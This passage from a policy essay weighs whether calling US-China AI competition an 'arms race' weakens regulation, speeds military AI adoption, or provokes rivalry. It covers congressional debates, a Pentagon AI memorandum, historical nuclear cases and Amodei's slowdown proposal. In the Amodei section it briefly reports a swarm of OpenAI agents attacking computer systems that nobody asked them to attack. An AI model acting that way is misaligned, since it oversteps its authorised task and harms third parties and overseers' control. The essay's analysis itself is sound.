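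A state might still race. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which states go ahead even though catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. A government with those preferences does benefit from moving fast. The preferences seem odd to me, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would end the country's sovereignty too. They make more sense for a government that thinks the danger is small, and much of the argument about racing is about how large the danger is.

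Wallace defines an arms race by how states behave, while Grace uses the term to describe their incentives. Under Wallace's definition, two states that pile up weapons to their own detriment are still in an arms race, and Scharre notes that arms races often bring little or no relative gain. People infer from the term that because others are racing, a country must accept very high risks and give up on persuading anyone to slow down. Grace's argument shows that this doesn't follow, but it doesn't show that Wallace's term is wrong.

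### Three competitions under one name

Diehl and Lambach recommended in 2022 that people stop using "arms race" for three different things: the general competition over AI technology, a possible military race in autonomous weapons, and the pursuit of superintelligence. Much of the disagreement above comes from writers who mean different ones.

They considered "arms race" certainly wrong for the general competition over AI and suggested "innovation race" instead. Scientists and companies, including Chinese ones, work together across borders, and everyone can gain from better technology, whereas an arms race typically leaves its participants no better off or worse off. This part of Roff's claim has held up well. Weber and Horowitz give reasons to expect hard competition, but not to think that most of it is about weapons.

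The term "arms race" fits autonomous weapons better. Diehl and Lambach saw elements of a real arms race there, and cited the "kamikaze drones" used in the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh. Arbel and Tokson report that Russia and Ukraine have since deployed drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. The Pentagon has tried to quadruple its spending on autonomous weapons in a single year. I think this may be an arms race in its early stages. A stronger claim would require evidence that Congress has provided the money and that China is building up at a similar pace, with the United States and China responding to each other.

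Diehl and Lambach's 2022 analysis has aged worst on superintelligence. They thought it could set off a true AI arms race, but called this unrealistic at the time and superintelligence itself a distant prospect, if it was possible at all. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that many people expected AI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade, and that a few thought it already had. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build such AI first. But Rendall and colleagues also find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

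## Whether calling it an arms race distorts policy

Critics say that calling AI development an arms race weakens regulation, rushes the military use of AI, and provokes the rivalry it describes. Showing that the phrase weakens regulation takes more than an example of a senator who used it and opposed regulation, since that senator might have opposed regulation anyway.

### Weaker regulation

The law professor Gilad Abiri collected much of the evidence on regulation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri examines what people use the term "arms race" for and leaves aside whether it is a fair description. The article describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a government gives up safety rules to let its companies pull ahead, expecting to set rules later from a position of strength.

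In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Its supporters warned that without it the country would lose the AI arms race to China. That year Gary Palmer, a Republican congressman, told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". Announcing another hearing, called "Winning the AI Race", Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". Companies had made similar arguments when the government asked for advice on the plan. OpenAI wrote that state rules could undermine national security, and Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

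Some politicians and companies cited the race as a reason for lighter rules, but others accepted that there was a race and drew the opposite conclusion. In his farewell address, President Biden insisted that America, not China, must lead in AI, and he also warned of new threats unless safeguards were in place. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* notes that his executive order on AI contained many guardrails, which ended when President Trump revoked it. Congress never enacted the ten-year ban. According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*, in June 2026 Trump's government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

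Someone who thinks we are in an AI race would conclude that we should drop the rules only if they also believed that a lead would last, that rules slow companies down, and that speed adds more to national security than oversight does. Abiri disputes all three beliefs, arguing for instance that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Calling AI development a race doesn't imply any of them, but it may make them easier to take for granted. That would be a real harm, though hard to measure.

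Companies that want light regulation have a commercial reason to want it, whatever the competition is called. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing on privacy already included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, the frame does change outcomes, because it helps requests get through that Congress would otherwise refuse. But her remark is about the word "China", and it would apply equally to requests unrelated to AI or an arms race.

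Abiri also uses "arms race frame" broadly, applying it to Google's phrase "global AI competition" as well as Palmer's statement, although Roff's claim was about military language. Palmer and the supporters of the ban used such language, while Cruz's remark and the title of the Action Plan mention only a race.

The evidence for China is thinner. The government's draft rules for generative AI would have required a license for every service. The final version of July 2023 dropped that requirement but kept security assessments, the filing of algorithms with the state and strict rules on content. Abiri connects the change to official talk of AI as a strategic contest but admits that the evidence is circumstantial, since outsiders can't follow the government's deliberations. A government that simply wanted its AI industry to grow might have made the same change.

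### Haste in military use

On January 9, 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth sent the Pentagon's leaders a memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, was to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He expected military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He told his staff to treat "the risks of not moving fast enough" as greater than those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI behavior that doesn't fully match what people intend.

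The memorandum orders the Pentagon to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion in buying them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The memorandum lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and tells them to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In a speech three days later, quoted in *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*, Hegseth contrasted America's "peacetime science fair" with its adversaries' "wartime arms race".

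This comes close to what Roff warned of in 2019. An official with the power to act argues in writing that the race requires speed, and therefore accepting more risk. The argument is also weak, because a model that misreads sensor data gives no advantage, however early it is deployed. A critic in Inkstick, a security magazine, thought the haste raised serious questions about performance, price and accountability, and could speed up an AI arms race.

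Still, the phrase "AI arms race" appears only once in the memorandum, in a paragraph about buying systems with replaceable parts, which is a sensible policy whether or not there is a race. Elsewhere Hegseth writes only of a "race", and he has other reasons for hurrying, since commercial models improve within months and he considers much of the department's procedure outdated. Scharre's milder term, "adoption competition", could support many of the same orders. But it emphasizes using the technology well, and someone who took that seriously would be slower to treat testing as an obstacle.

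If the United States and China are in the early stages of an arms race in autonomous weapons, Hegseth's description is partly accurate, and correcting it would not slow him down.

### Whether the frame fulfils itself

In mid-2026 the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge University published "Reimagining the Arms Race", a set of essays against the metaphor. The project's director, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, called the metaphor "a self-fulfilling prophecy". According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she argued that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race will follow one rule, "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing similarly argues that talk of a race is pushing the United States and China into a cycle of mistrust just when they most need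 to cooperate.

The mechanism resembles a security dilemma, except that it starts with words. American leaders announce a race, Chinese leaders hear a threat and speed up, and the Americans take the speed-up as proof that they were right. Showing this would require examples of Chinese decisions that responded to American talk rather than American actions, and there is little evidence of any. China had already published its plan to lead the world in AI when Wired declared a new global arms race in 2017. When China's ambassador Zhang Jun complained to the UN Security Council in 2023, he objected to policies, accusing "a certain developed country" of obstructing other countries' technological development and building exclusive clubs. Washington could have restricted chip sales without calling AI an arms race, and Beijing would presumably have minded just as much.

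The economist Diane Coyle calls the arms race metaphor "actively harmful" for "middle powers" in the Bennett School essay *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026). By "middle powers" she means the OECD and middle-income countries other than the United States and China. The metaphor makes a national interest in AI look like a choice between two sides. Coyle thinks these countries should instead study their place in global production. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods is in components, and AI depends on chips, minerals, energy and networks that cross many borders. A government could find its weakest points, support open-source models to reduce its dependence on foreign companies, buy from domestic suppliers and enforce competition law.

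Coyle's examples suggest that the metaphor doesn't constrain every government's policy. Vietnam backs a national technology company, FPT, while welcoming foreign talent, data and computing. India sells its digital public infrastructure abroad. Both chose these policies amid widespread talk of a race between America and China. Britain has done worse, in her view, because it picked AI as a growth industry and then signaled a retreat from enforcing competition law against the dominant firms. But Coyle connects Britain's dilemma to American political support for those firms, and a different metaphor would not remove that pressure. She also says that the rivalry between America and China may be one reason the metaphor is so persistent.

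### The missile gap and the German bomb

The best historical evidence that talk of a race can mislead a government comes from nuclear weapons. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe two cases in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022.

In the late 1950s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. They feared this "missile gap" would let Moscow blackmail the world, or even destroy American forces in a first strike, so they pressed for a rapid build-up. In 1961 a US intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The Army and the Navy had doubted the gap, but others sidelined them, and the real numbers stayed secret for years. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the build-up hastened the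 present situation, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

The other case is the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and other scientists urged the United States to develop one because they feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash program, after his advisers told him that a bomb would take three or four years. The Manhattan Project went on, and in 1944 it cost 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product. Belfield and Ruhl concede that the scientists were right to start, given what they knew in 1942. But they argue that better intelligence could have changed the decision, and that without the American project the Soviet Union would have had no secrets to steal and would have taken longer to build its own bomb.

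Both cases show that a false belief about a rival can start or speed up a build-up, but neither is much evidence about the effect of metaphors. A plain statement that the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles, with no mention of a race or a gap, would have caused the same alarm, and the remedy was to count the missiles. If anything, the cases are a reason to invest in intelligence work, which a government could do whatever terms it used.

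Belfield and Ruhl wrote in 2022 that American experts had no need to panic about an "AI gap", since the United States and its allies dominated chips and high-impact research. Chinese models have come much closer since then. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Fear of Chinese capability therefore has a better basis than fear of the missile gap had. China's intentions are less certain. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, the German bomb is the closer parallel, because Germany also had the scientists but had not decided on a crash program.

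The two also quote the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake. So a country might spend heavily to match a capability its rival doesn't have.

### Believing that a lead matters

Leaders may also favor speed because they think a lead over China matters, not because of a metaphor. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a useful case because he wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on standards and on limits to the pace, and that democratic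 governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

But Amodei also argued, as Bauschard (2026) recounts in *The Race to What?*, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A Chinese lead, he wrote, "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", since those projects could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. This limit comes from a belief about what China would do, so banning the phrase "arms race" would not remove it.

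If American companies were four months ahead, as OpenAI was with its first reasoning model, they could delay for only about four months before losing their lead. Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two". Unless the lead grows, the rest of that time has to come from an agreement with China. Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead by keeping advanced chips out of China, so he uses a race argument to allow more time for caution. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were neck and neck, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead.

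People who share his concern about China favor quite different policies. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, rejects the slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making AI safe would take many years of slower work, far more than the American lead allows, and so favors pausing research and negotiating with Beijing. They disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much time there is, and dropping the term "arms race" would not settle either question.

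The metaphor may still shape the belief. A race has a single ranking, so "China leads in AI" sounds like a complete statement. Bauschard asks what the lead would be in. One country could have the better model for mathematics while the other had AI in more factories, and drones also need minerals, energy and people who can build them. An official who assumes a single ranking could mistake a better benchmark score for a military threat. Commercial interest may also shape the belief. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race when he proposed to slow it.

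### Agreements in the middle of a race

The agreements that the United States and China reached on AI in September 2026 suggest that the arms-race frame does not make cooperation impossible. Trump had said that beating China mattered most in the AI race, yet when Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

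The White House and Xinhua reported matching commitments but used different names for the subject. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported a dialogue on "artificial intelligence".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as referring both to "any military decisions" and to a "major military operation". The narrower wording might not cover a single drone choosing a single target. That same week the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement.

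These talks count against the strongest form of the consequence claim. Rivals can cooperate while calling each other rivals, as the superpowers did in the Cold War. Advocates of restraint have also used the frame, as in the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons. But the commitments are modest, and they might have been larger in a calmer climate. Trump himself has made the argument Abiri describes. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

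### Whether the words change minds

An experiment could separate the effect of the term "arms race" from the effect of the rivalry itself. Researchers would give two groups the same facts about Chinese AI, call the situation an arms race for one group only, and ask both how much testing a new system needs. No one seems to have published such an experiment with officials or the public.

The closest evidence is from January 2019, when GovAI published *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The study showed Americans different messages about an arms race between the two countries and asked for their views on policy. Most of the messages had little effect. With one message, agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27 percent, so talk of an arms race does not always make people want more weapons. But the messages made arguments, so their effect can't be attributed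 to the label "arms race" alone.

Framing can affect opinions about AI in general. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as "Pandora's box". But those frames present AI as good or bad, while the arms-race frame is about who else has it.

Polls show that many voters accept the idea of an AI race and still want rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competition for dominance. Yet in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. An earlier poll that TIME reported also found a large majority skeptical of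 racing ahead without regulation. If the arms race framing does weaken regulation, it probably does so by influencing officials and legislators, whom these polls did not cover.

### "Innovation race"

Diehl and Lambach's proposed replacement, "innovation race", reached a wider academic audience in 2025, when Schmid, Diehl and colleagues published "Arms Race or Innovation Race?" in the journal Geopolitics. The term describes the general competition better, but it would do little about weaker regulation, because Cruz and Hegseth could both adopt it and keep their conclusions. Cruz already argued against regulation by saying that America should "outrace" China in innovation. Hegseth, in his memorandum, described "a race characterized by dynamic and unpredictable innovation" in a passage that prefers small teams to process.

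Calling it an innovation race might help more with mistrust between governments, because a country is more likely to benefit from a rival's innovation, such as a better cancer scanner, than from a rival's weapon. Coyle's middle powers could also take part without choosing a side, although the word "race" would still suggest that only the leading countries matter.

Harding's preferred comparison, the space race, also uses the word "race". She chose it because diplomacy turned that rivalry into a framework of rules, so she evidently doesn't think the word excludes cooperation. If the word causes most of the harm, its replacement has to be plainer, like Roff's "AI +". A senator who had to specify what China might win, whether drones, chip production or market share, would also have to explain how a particular safety rule affected it.
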